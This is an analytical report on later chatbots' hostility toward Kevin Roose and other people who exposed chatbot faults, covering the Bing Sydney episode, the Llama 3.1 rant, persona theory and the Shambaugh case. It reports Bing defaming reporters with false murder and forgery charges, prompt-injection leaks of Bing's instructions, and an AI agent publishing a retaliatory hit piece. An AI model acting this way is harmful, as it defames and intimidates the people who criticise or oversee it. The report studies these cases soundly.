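# Later chatbots' hostility toward journalists who reported earlier chatbot misbehavior

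## The Sydney episode and how a chatbot comes to describe a person

Since 2023, several chatbots have produced hostile descriptions of journalists who had reported on a chatbot's misbehavior. The best-known case involves Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the New York Times and now a contributing writer at The Atlantic. In February 2023, Roose published a disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney internally. Over the next year and a half, chatbots from other companies answered questions about Roose with criticism and sometimes abuse, including a tirade from a model in Meta's Llama 3 family. Roose came to suspect that coverage of the episode had caused this hostility. Whether he was right depends partly on what happened in February 2023 and partly on how chatbots generate statements about named people.

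### Two hours with Bing

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It added a chat window beside the search box. The chat used a large language model from OpenAI, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The model was an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft (2023) called it more powerful than ChatGPT in *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*.

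Reports of trouble came within days, before Roose wrote about Sydney. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists them in order. Ars Technica reported on 10 February that a user had tricked the chatbot into disclosing its secrets, and on 14 February that it "loses its mind" when someone feeds it an Ars Technica article. The list also includes a forum post from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained about a misbehaving "Sidney" that Microsoft was then testing quietly.

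Roose had his own session on the evening of 14 February. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), appeared two days later with the full transcript. He described the chatbot as having two personas. "Search Bing" resembled a cheerful, erratic reference librarian, while Sydney, which emerged in long and personal conversations, seemed more like a moody teenager trapped inside a search engine.

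The transcript shows how much Roose's questions contributed to the chatbot's replies. Roose supplied the name Sydney in his third message. In his fifteenth he brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide, and then asked the chatbot to describe its own and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot replied that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free. Roose asked for more. Three times the chatbot began to list or explain destructive acts, and each time the text stopped and a stock refusal appeared. When the chatbot asked to change the subject, Roose urged it "as a friend" to keep going, and in its next reply it called him "pushy or manipulative". About an hour in, the chatbot announced that it was Sydney and that it loved him. It kept returning to that theme for most of the remaining conversation, telling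 Roose that he and his spouse did not love each other. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave ordinary shopping advice from the web and then went back to declaring its love.

Roose admitted in the column that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. He guessed that the model had drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions had created a context that made unhinged replies more likely. Because Roose published the whole exchange, Sydney's complaint about him was on the web months or years before later models trained on web text.

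### Limits, and fame

On 15 February, before the column ran, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the intended tone. It explained that long sessions confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to reflect the tone of the person asking.

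On 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. A turn was one question and one reply. Under that rule, Roose's session would have ended ten messages before the shadow self came up. In March, Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported that the daily limit had risen to 120.

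The story spread far beyond technology news. By 18 February, Mollman (2023) was treating Roose's unease in Fortune as perhaps the most prominent sign of how strange the new Bing was. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalled constant news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin. He called the column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He wrote that Microsoft "gave Bing a lobotomy" after it ran, and that other companies removed anything like a strong personality from their chatbots. He had heard that engineers at one company listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as the top priority for an upcoming release.

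That retrospective simplifies the order of events, since Scott had raised the idea of limits before publication. But it put into print, under Roose's name, the story that a reporter wrote a column and a chatbot lost its personality. That story could have appeared many times in the training data of a model trained on web text from 2024.

### What training leaves behind

If someone asks a chatbot without web access "What do you think of reporter X?", everything in its answer must come from the conversation or from the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets.

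In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer shows the model a very large collection of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next fragment a little better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that accurately continuing a forum argument requires more than grammar. It also requires some model of the people arguing, with their goals, habits and styles. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

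During pretraining, each passage that mentions a reporter shifts the model's weights slightly, making certain employers, topics and adjectives more probable after the reporter's name. The model has no file on the reporter to consult, but these tendencies can be quite specific. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test on the "base" version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained. Given 143 words of an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee that was newer than the model, it named Lee as the author. Its continuation in Lee's style was poor, perhaps because the training data contained too little of his writing. Far more text is available for a writer like Roose, who has a decade of columns at the Times and several books, and much of that text has nothing to do with Sydney.

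A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Given a question about reporter X, it might add more interview questions. Developers first got around this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, so that the most likely continuation was an answer.

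Then they added post-training. Understanding AI reports that in early 2022 OpenAI trained a model on chat sessions that people had written, hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies, and used the rankings to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. For the question about X, this stage mostly affects how the model answers. If raters favor balance, the model will tend to give a career summary with a sentence on criticisms, and will rarely include insults.

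Marks and colleagues survey evidence that, after post-training, models still use much of what they learned before it, so a polite model may retain an unflattering association that it rarely expresses. They caution that current tools may find reused structure more easily than new structure, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### What retrieval brings in

Bing also drew on web search results, which it reviewed, summarized and linked to, according to Microsoft's launch post. In its review of the first week, Microsoft called the material that Bing passes to the model "grounding data" and said it planned to send four times as much of it for factual queries.

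This system instead turns the question about reporter X into a web search and puts extracts from the top-ranked pages into the model's context, the text from which it predicts its answer. The model's weights don't change. If the first result is an angry essay about X, the answer may repeat the essay's charges, even if X's name never appeared in the training data. If the essay disappears from the web, the charges may disappear from the answer the same day, whereas an association in the weights stays until the company trains or adjusts the model again.

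Links only partly help a reader tell whether an answer came from search or from training. The model's weights still determine how it words its summary, so a harsh answer that cites three pages may get its facts from the pages and its harshness from training. Asking the same question with search switched off is a cleaner test.

### One question, many answers

A chatbot asked about reporter X twice will probably give different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. For example, after "Reporter X is" a model might give "respected" a probability of 60 percent, "controversial" 30 percent and "dishonest" 10 percent. Someone who asked twenty times would then have an 88 percent chance of seeing "dishonest" at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a screenshot of that one answer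 would not show the other nineteen. Each word also becomes part of the context for the next, so an answer that begins by calling the reporter "dishonest" is more likely to continue with an accusation.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. "Why do chatbots hate reporter X?" assumes that they do, and a model that mirrors its user will tend to supply reasons. In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded such a goal. The unfinished thought implied a scheming AI, and the model had seen many examples of those in pretraining.

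Users also rarely see the instructions that a company places ahead of their question. Understanding AI reports that in July 2025 the X account for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic messages in its replies to users. Somebody had added instructions that included not being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way. Understanding AI suggests that the account got worse because it was reading users' reactions to its own posts, but the difference could also come from the new instructions, which xAI traced to a change that fed the account on X. Either way, two services with the same name can give very different answers about the same person.

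All of these influences bear on the persona, the character that the model speaks as. In Marks and colleagues' account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. A short formula captures the idea:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(answer | persona, context)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can play, so a hostile answer about X can become more likely in two ways. The assistant itself may become more critical of X, or the context may make another, more hostile character more probable. In February 2024 a Reddit user addressed Microsoft's chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, as "SupremacyAGI" and objected to having to worship it. Copilot typically replied to the prompt by claiming to be the user's superior and master. Nobody had trained Copilot to demand worship, but the prompt implied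 a character that did.

Long conversations can gradually have the same effect, because every out-of-character reply joins the context and makes the next one more likely. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program found a pattern inside three openly available models that tracks how strongly they are playing the assistant. The pattern weakened when simulated users talked about AI consciousness or their own distress, and the models began agreeing with dubious claims. When the researchers strengthened the pattern directly, ordinary assistant behavior returned. Roose's session was long and he kept asking about the chatbot's feelings, so this kind of drift could plausibly explain Sydney's behavior, but the experiment used other models and cannot prove it. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) had already offered a similar reading based on the transcript alone,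 treating it as an improvised scene.

### Dating a cause

Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. The test on Lee's article relied on this because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and cannot have memorized something Lee wrote later. Likewise, if a model with a cutoff before 16 February 2023 attacks Roose with search switched off, his column is not the cause. Training on reporters' stories almost certainly did not cause the Bing chatbot's attacks on them that February, since the model existed before the stories did and could have received them only through retrieval or a user's message.

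A later cutoff proves much less. The model could have trained on the column, but also on older criticism of Roose, other people's articles about Sydney, and jokes about the marriage. The cutoff doesn't show that the developer included any particular page. The date can also mislead, because post-training may use newer text than pretraining did and companies replace models without renaming the product. Some text about Sydney also predates the column, so a model with a January 2023 cutoff could have trained on the forum complaint about "Sidney" but not on anything Roose wrote about the chatbot.

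### "Hostile" as a description of text

In this report, a hostile answer is one that attacks or disparages a named person. "Hostile" describes the text and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Bing's chatbot compared Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. According to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but the hostility still floored him.

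People still disagree about whether there is ever a mind behind such text. The biologist Richard Dawkins concluded in 2026, after long conversations with Claude, that it was conscious, and Gleick wrote a rebuttal, *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. The science fiction author Ted Chiang sides with Gleick. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes his comparison of a chatbot to a character in a generated dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. Letting a human type one part, Chiang argues, does not make the other less fictional. Marks and colleagues also think it risky to credit a language model with beliefs or goals, but they consider it sensible to speak of the beliefs and goals of the character it plays, as a reader does with a character in a novel. On that view, "Sydney resents Roose" could be true in the way that a statement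 about Hamlet is true, but that would leave open whether the software resents anybody.

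## What chatbots said about reporters: the case reports

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot attacked several of the reporters who were writing about its faults, usually within days of their stories. There is much less public evidence of what later chatbots with no connection to Bing said about Kevin Roose. It consists of Roose's description of screenshots from readers, one lukewarm sentence from Google's Gemini, and a rant from Llama 3 that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The rant is by far the most striking, but it very probably came from a model without assistant training that was writing as Sydney.

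### Bing on the reporters who covered it

On 8 February 2023, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing's chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions through prompt injection, typing text that the model treats as a new instruction. Ars Technica reported the leak, and its reporter Benj Edwards wrote the follow-up about the chatbot's erratic behavior. Gareth Corfield of the Telegraph then asked the chatbot about Edwards's story.

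*Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes the chatbot's replies. The chatbot first said that the article was untrue and the screenshots were fake. It then said Edwards was not "a neutral or objective journalist" but "a hostile and malicious attacker" and "a liar and a fraud". One reply cleared Ars Technica of publishing fake news and blamed only Edwards.

The forgery charge was false, since Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the leaked instructions were genuine. Harrison Dupré writes that the attack was unprompted. But she describes Corfield's input only as "a fairly simple query", so it is hard to judge how far the questions invited the abuse.

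Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press questioned the chatbot himself after the AP ran his story about glitches in AI search on 9 February. The chatbot compared him to dictators, complained about the AP's coverage and accused him of a murder in the 1990s on flimsy or invented evidence. O'Brien gave a first-hand account of the exchange in an AP story on 17 February.

Marvin von Hagen was a student in Munich, not a reporter, but his case shows how Bing could react to text written well after its training. He repeated Liu's trick and posted the result on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

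Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware got access after Roose's column came out. He asked the chatbot pointed questions, including "who has harmed you and what do you want to do about it?", which assumes that someone had harmed it. When Piltch asked about the column, the chatbot called it "a hoax and a fabrication". When he asked what it would like to do to Roose, it said it would report him to his editor for "violating journalistic ethics" and sue him. It also listed outlets that had supposedly published false information about it, including The Verge, The Hill, Yahoo News and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

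Piltch checked the chatbot's reasons. It had cited a low score from Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets, to support its claim that the Times was unreliable. The actual score was 42.47, and Ad Fontes counts anything above 40 as good. For Ars Technica, the chatbot linked to an Ad Fontes page that rated the site as reliable. For ZDNet, it acknowledged that the ratings were high, but gave the site's report on the prompt injection as a reason for distrust. Search had given the chatbot a topic and something to cite, but the disparagement was not in the cited ratings. It came from other pages, the model's weights or the course of the conversation.

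Piltch reports that he got these answers without prompt injection, and that the one injection he tried failed. His record is incomplete because the app erased some provocative replies before they finished appearing. He reconstructs one threat, against Liu, from memory.

The writer Alex Kantrowitz asked the chatbot a gentler question, what it thought of its conversation with Roose, and posted a screenshot of the answer. Tangermann quotes much of it in *Bing AI Responds After Trying to Break Up Writer's Marriage*. The chatbot began by expressing "mixed feelings" and some appreciation for the chance to show its personality. It then accused Roose of distorting the chat, publishing it without permission, and having "exploited and abused me by using me for his own entertainment and profit". It also mentioned that the Times had printed the entire conversation, other outlets had picked it up, and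 Roose had posted excerpts on Twitter. Those details must have come from search results or Kantrowitz's messages.

The answers to Piltch and Kantrowitz contradict each other. According to one, Roose invented the conversation, while according to the other, it was real and he was wrong to publish it. Each complaint fit the exchange it appeared in, but together they do not show a consistent view of what Roose had done. Quoting only one as the chatbot's opinion of him would have misled readers.

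The Washington Post also interviewed the chatbot that month. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists the interview in *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* under its headline, according to which the chatbot called itself Sydney and objected to being interviewed. The headline describes a complaint about press attention but no attack on Roose or any other reporter.

All of these answers came from the system the reporters were covering, so they are not evidence that a later model learned anything. But they added to the published examples of an AI complaining about Roose, more than a year before Llama 3 came out.

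### What readers sent to Roose

Most of what is known about the later answers comes from Roose's column of 30 August 2024, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* In a passage that Longreads reprints, he wrote that for months after the Sydney story readers had sent him screenshots in which chatbots "seemed oddly hostile" whenever his name came up. He doesn't say in the passage how many screenshots he received or which systems were involved. The screenshots also leave out people who asked about Roose and got a dull answer, since they had no reason to send it to him.

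The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) describe the pattern in more detail in *AI Gossip*. When asked a question like "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", chatbots would often give basic facts about his job and career, followed by criticism. Their example is Gemini's remark that Roose's "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". They do not give the date, the version of Gemini or the exact question, or say whether Gemini had searched the web.

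This is a weak example of hostility. The sentence disparages Roose's work, so it fits the definition, but "can sometimes" hedges it twice and it doesn't mention Sydney or chatbots. Balanced profiles usually contain some criticism, and sensationalism is an obvious criticism to make of a popular technology columnist. The remark would be stronger evidence of hostility if Gemini had described comparable columnists more kindly when asked the same question, but Krueger and Osler report no such comparison.

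They make the stronger claim that, as far as they know, chatbots had not picked up this criticism from human commentators, because people were not accusing Roose of manipulating Sydney or of being prone to sensationalism. They are mistaken about manipulation, at least. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), a paper that applies linguistic anthropology to language models, mentions critics who accused Roose of a lack of ethical consideration toward Sydney as a conversational partner. In the paper's own unflattering reading of the transcript, Roose presses Sydney to continue with its apocalyptic ideas while the chatbot pleads to change the subject, and Sydney's angry replies are quite appropriate by the norms of English conversation.

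That paper appeared a few months after the Llama rant, so it cannot show by itself that such criticism was available to train on, but the February 2023 texts can. In the published transcript, Sydney accuses Roose of manipulation, and Kantrowitz's screenshot adds accusations of exploitation and abuse. A later model could have learned these accusations from those texts without reading any human critics.

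At the opposite extreme, the web developer Bjarnason, in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, takes a hostile answer to mean only that people online commonly say they hate Roose. He gives no count of such statements. He also quotes another answer from the same column, which begins "I love Kevin Roose!" and was given after Roose had set out to change what chatbots said about him.

### Tracing the Llama rant

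In the passage that Longreads reprints, Roose wrote that a user had recently asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" and received a bitter rant several paragraphs long. Krueger and Osler quote more of the reply, including the accusation that Roose made Sydney "feel special and unique" and then manipulated it with "different strategies, such as flattery, sympathy or threat", and the last line, "I hate Kevin Roose."

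Some retellings change who was asking. In *How To Get Hated by AI*, Bhargava writes that Roose himself put the question to Llama 3, but by Roose's own account, someone else did. The difference matters because a user who goes looking for Sydney will set up a conversation differently from a reporter who types his own name into a chatbot.

The user was very probably the person who posts on X as xlr8harder. On 2 August 2024, four weeks before the column, that account posted a rant about Roose from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was emulating Sydney. The subject, timing and model family all match Roose's description. Roose's "Llama 3" could refer to this model, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, uses that name for the whole family, including the model with 405 billion parameters. Meta released base and post-trained versions of that model, and Roose's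 phrase could mean either.

Other writers also pointed to the base version. Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, called its output probably the most striking Sydney material so far, and noted that it did not come from the "instruct" version, which has had post-training. In *AI #76*, that same month, the newsletter writer thezvi passed on a warning from Janus, a pseudonymous experimenter with language models. Janus thought alignment researchers should be very alarmed at how easily Llama 3.1 405B could simulate Sydney "with zero examples given". thezvi was not alarmed, and saw no reason to expect anything else from a base model. He also paraphrased Roose as suggesting that people might avoid this sort of thing, so Roose had evidently seen some of the material before he wrote the column.

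How the user set up the conversation is less clear, because none of these accounts prints the text that came before the question. "Zero examples" means that nobody had to paste in samples of Sydney's writing, but it does not rule out an instruction. Gwern writes that people could call up Sydney from this model by name, so a line identifying the speaker as Sydney may have been enough. The wording of the question, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?", also suggests that the user was addressing Sydney, since people would ask this of somebody who used to know him, and it would be an odd way to ask Meta's assistant for information about a journalist.

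It is also uncertain whether the rant was in the first person. Krueger and Osler write that Roose made Sydney "feel special and unique", but the name is outside the quotation marks, so the original may have said "Sydney" or "me". If it said "me", then the model wrote "I hate Kevin Roose" as a line for a character who already had a grievance.

Under either reading, the rant is poor evidence of what ordinary users of Meta's products would have seen. Meta's assistant might have given the same user a paragraph about Roose's books, whereas a base model only continues its prompt, and this prompt apparently set up an interview with Sydney.

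The rant is better evidence about what the model had learned. If the prompt did little more than name Sydney, the model must have already learned to connect Sydney with Roose, and have had some idea of what Sydney might hold against him. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since Meta collects huge amounts of web text, a model this large memorizes efficiently, and no post-training had suppressed the persona. He adds that much of Sydney's original writing survives only in screenshots, which a model trained on text cannot read. Llama 3.1 would then have learned about Sydney mostly from typed copies and from what people wrote about the episode. If the prompt instead included a summary of the quarrel, the model would have needed to know much less beforehand. Only the full prompt would show which was the case.

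### Newer models

A brief search of research papers and the web, excluding news archives, found no published account of anyone repeating the Roose question with models from 2025 or 2026. Models from those years may well have given other hostile answers about reporters.

Newer models can still play Sydney. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta write animal fables, some of them as hidden metaphors for the relationship between humans and AI. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no system prompt, with the original Bing instructions from 2023, and with the single line "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this produced 4,536 texts, including some refusals.

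The one-line instruction contains nothing about Sydney except the name, so whatever the model adds must come from its training. Milička and Bednářová note that the original chatbot often repeated nearly identical phrases in parallel, probably because Microsoft had set up the random choice of words badly. Newer models do not have that fault, yet under the one-line instruction Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a fable in which a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses in parallel phrases of this kind. This suggests imitation but does not prove it, because it is a single example and parallel phrasing is common in fables.

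The full Bing instructions worked less well. Under them, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fables.

Milička and Bednářová did not ask any of these Sydneys about Roose, but their method would suit the question. They criticize studies that use consumer chatbots with an uncertain model version and unknown hidden instructions, and that gather small samples by hand, because nobody can repeat the work. The later answers about Roose have much the same problems. Asking a fixed set of models about Roose and a dozen other columnists, a hundred times each with search switched off, would tell us more than all the screenshots.

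### Bernklau and Shambaugh

Two other cases often come up alongside Roose's. They resemble it less than they seem to.

In 2024 Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot, accused the German court reporter Martin Bernklau of crimes he had spent years reporting on, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. The system likely confused him with the accused because his byline appeared on many articles about those crimes. The Decoder's account is only a few lines long and does not quote Copilot.

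For Bernklau, the result was arguably worse than anything Llama wrote about Roose, because a stranger could easily believe it. But Copilot's error was confusion rather than hostility. Bernklau had been covering trials, not chatbots, so Copilot had no reason, real or imagined, to side against him. It apparently just got his biography wrong, whereas Bing insulted O'Brien and accused him of murder during a quarrel about his coverage.

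Scott Shambaugh, who is not a reporter, helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. According to Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, the account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* adds that the agent had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions for evidence that he was a hypocrite, and had called him selfish.

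Shambaugh did not know at first whether a person had ordered the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he considers that entirely possible, but also explains how the agent could have attacked him without an order. OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that describes their personality and that they can edit. The default file includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and an agent cast as a helpful scientific programmer might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity. The operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces a later post by Shambaugh, reports that the operator called the agent a social experiment and had switched it between models from several companies. This switching makes it difficult to attribute the attack to any one model.

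The day after the attack, Shambaugh wondered what another agent searching the internet would make of it. This is close to Roose's situation, except that a later system could retrieve the agent's post without having trained on it.

Ars Technica soon ran a story about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and then admitted that AI had made them up. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot tried to read his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and invented plausible quotes when it couldn't. He had tried to turn the blocking off but failed. If he is right, a chatbot looking into the dispute might be able to read the agent's accusations but not his reply. In the invented quotes, he warns about AI agents in terms he might well have used. The AI system got his words wrong, but it was not hostile to him and did not make the harsh judgment he had in mind.

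Human readers were less sympathetic to Shambaugh. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

### The cases compared

In the table, "same system" means that the person had criticized, exposed or rejected the very system that produced the text.

| Case | Same or later system | Retrieval or weights | Insult or false fact | Quality of the record |
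|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, February 2023 | Same (Bing) | Retrieval or text in the chat | Insults and a false charge of forgery | Replies quoted at length, questions missing |
| O'Brien, February 2023 | Same (Bing) | Retrieval or text in the chat | Insults and a false accusation of murder | First-hand report by the target |
| Roose, asked about by Piltch, February 2023 | Same (Bing) | Retrieval, with ratings misreported | False charge of fabrication, talk of a lawsuit | First-hand, but the app erased some replies |
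| Roose, asked about by Kantrowitz, February 2023 | Same (Bing) | Retrieval or text in the chat | Accusations of exploitation and abuse | Screenshot, quoted in part |
| Roose, readers' screenshots, 2023–24 | Later, various | Unknown | Unspecified hostility | Roose's description, no count |
| Roose, Gemini, by August 2024 | Later | Unknown | Mild criticism | One sentence, no version or exact question |
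| Roose, Llama, August 2024 | Later, very probably the base version of Llama 3.1 405B | Weights, plus an unknown prompt | Insults and a charge of manipulation | Question and fragments, preceding text missing |
| Bernklau, Copilot, 2024 | Neither, since he had not covered chatbots | Unknown | False facts | Short second-hand report |
| Shambaugh, AI agent, February 2026 | Same (the agent whose code he rejected) | Web research and the agent's own exchange with him | Accusations of prejudice, hypocrisy and selfishness | Public posts by both sides, anonymous account from the operator |

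## Five explanations and what each predicts

Roose gave his theory of the hostile answers in his August 2024 column, in a passage that Bjarnason quotes. He said that AI researchers he had spoken to, including some who had worked on Bing, supported it. The theory makes two claims. The first is that companies scraped many of the Sydney stories from the web and trained other AI systems on them. The second is that those systems "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot" and so "saw me as a threat."

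"In other words" leaves out a large step, because the data claim can be true even if the threat claim is false. A model can associate Bob Woodward with the end of Richard Nixon's presidency without taking Nixon's side. Similarly, it can associate Roose with the end of Sydney only as a piece of news.

### What the training dates allow

Meta publishes training cutoffs for its Llama models, so outsiders can partly check the data claim. For Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024, Meta lists a cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Llama 3.1, which very probably produced the rant, it lists December 2023 for all three sizes.

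Roose's column appeared on 16 February 2023, and by 24 February Fortune (2023) was covering his exchange together with Sydney's earlier quarrel with a user in India. The models with a December cutoff could have trained on about ten months of articles, jokes and arguments about the episode, and the 8-billion-parameter model on about six weeks' worth.

Some texts were published too late for any of these models to have learned from them in pretraining. They include Roose's February 2024 retrospective, with its line about Microsoft giving Bing a lobotomy, and a Defector piece from about May 2024 that called him a "credulous dumbass". If Llama 3.1 learned in pretraining that a reporter had put an end to a chatbot, it did so from text written by the end of 2023.

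Matching dates show only that a model could have trained on the coverage, and Meta describes its training data only as a mix of publicly available online material. Better evidence is that people could bring up the Sydney persona in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B by using its name. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose for The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that web text a model memorizes is "memorialized in the language model". The claim that the coverage was in the training data is very likely true, at least for this model.

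### From association to threat

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to Roko's basilisk, according to the passage in Longreads. The basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful future AI that keeps track of its enemies, including people who knew it might exist but did not help create it, and punishes them for eternity. Hearing about it is therefore supposed to give people a reason to help.

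The basilisk in the thought experiment keeps records and carries out a plan. The hostile answers about Roose aren't evidence that a chatbot does either, since models produced them in response to questions.

The threat explanation doesn't require a basilisk. Post-training teaches a model to speak as an AI, and a character that speaks as an AI might side with the chatbot in a story about a chatbot and a reporter. The web contains examples of that attitude. When Piltch interviewed Bing for Tom's Hardware, Bing said it favored letting AIs sue people because this "would help me and other chatbots to protect our reputation and credibility".

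If the threat explanation is right, hostility should depend on what a reporter did rather than on the reporter's name. A model should also be hostile toward an invented reporter whose story got an invented chatbot shut down, but not toward one whose story led to a toaster recall. Answers about Roose alone cannot establish this, because his name is always paired with what he did.

### AI gossip, and the people who criticized Roose

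Krueger and Osler accept Roose's theory, including the threat, and use his case to argue that chatbots gossip. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a hearer about someone who is absent. It must also be "juicy", meaning it goes beyond common knowledge and typically judges the absent person for breaking a norm. "Karen works for an insurance company" is not gossip, but "Pam is a liar" can be. Gossip also feels intimate, as if the speaker had chosen it for this hearer.

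Intimacy is the hardest condition for software to meet. Krueger and Osler place it in the user's experience and do not claim that chatbots have consciousness or motives. They argue that companies encourage this intimacy with memory features, voice modes and a chatty tone.

Krueger and Osler call answers like Gemini's bot-to-user gossip. They consider bot-to-bot gossip, in which claims about a person pass from one chatbot into another's training data without the person knowing, more dangerous and call it "feral". People stop listening to a human gossip whose claims become too implausible, but there is no such check on claims passing between chatbots. Krueger and Osler also expect people to plant gossip in chatbots deliberately. For example, a film star's publicist might plant a flattering story about a hospital visit.

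Krueger and Osler call these harms "technosocial" because they start online and damage a person's relations and opportunities offline. Someone with a damaged reputation could lose a job or a lease without learning why. Krueger and Osler suggest that future employers might have hesitated to hire Roose if he had not written openly about the answers. They also foresee lasting shame, and that users will feel betrayed when they discover that a companion chatbot has been gossiping about them.

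The real cases they cite for reputational damage are false claims about people, like Copilot's about Bernklau, which a chatbot can produce without any gossip from another chatbot. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. It also cited a nonexistent Washington Post article for a claim that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment.

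Krueger and Osler's case for bot-to-bot gossip leans heavily on the premise that no person had accused Roose of manipulation or sensationalism. Several people had criticized him in print within days of the column:

- In a newsletter that came out the Sunday after the column, Marx wrote that Roose had sat at a computer for hours "seemingly hoping you'd go off the rails", and called the result misleading.
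- Pirate Wires ran an essay called *It's a Chat Bot, Kevin*, which put the words "technology columnist" in mocking quotation marks.
- Thurrott, in *Liar (Premium)*, pointed out that Roose had raved about the new Bing a week earlier, and told him "you brought this on yourself".
- thezvi's *AI #1* (2023) had a section headed "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story".

However seriously thezvi meant that heading, it contains the very accusation that Krueger and Osler believed nobody had made.

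Bing accused Roose of exploitation in a screenshot that Tangermann quoted in February 2023. This gives Krueger and Osler some support, because a chatbot's complaint about Roose became available to later chatbots. But people chose to publish both the screenshot and the transcript, so this was not gossip passing between machines without people involved. Krueger and Osler's definition also excludes celebrity gossip and common knowledge, and an accusation in a widely read Times transcript is arguably both.

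Sydney's admirers are another plausible source of the hostility, since some of them may have blamed Roose for the limits Microsoft imposed the day after his column. Dated posts blaming him are hard to find. Gwern quotes the investor Marc Andreessen writing "FREE SYDNEY", but the quotation is from 6 August 2024 and does not mention Roose. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* dates that model's release to 23 July, so Andreessen's post came too late to influence it. A post from 2023 that blamed Roose by name would be important evidence, because a model could then have learned the whole grievance from a person, including the idea that Roose was a danger to chatbots.

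### Borrowed opinion

Bjarnason's explanation is nearly the opposite of Krueger and Osler's. He says a hostile answer only repeats the most common response to Roose's name on the internet. He considers it a category error to treat language models as thinking entities, and he mocks the idea of a chatbot judging Roose for sins against its own kind.

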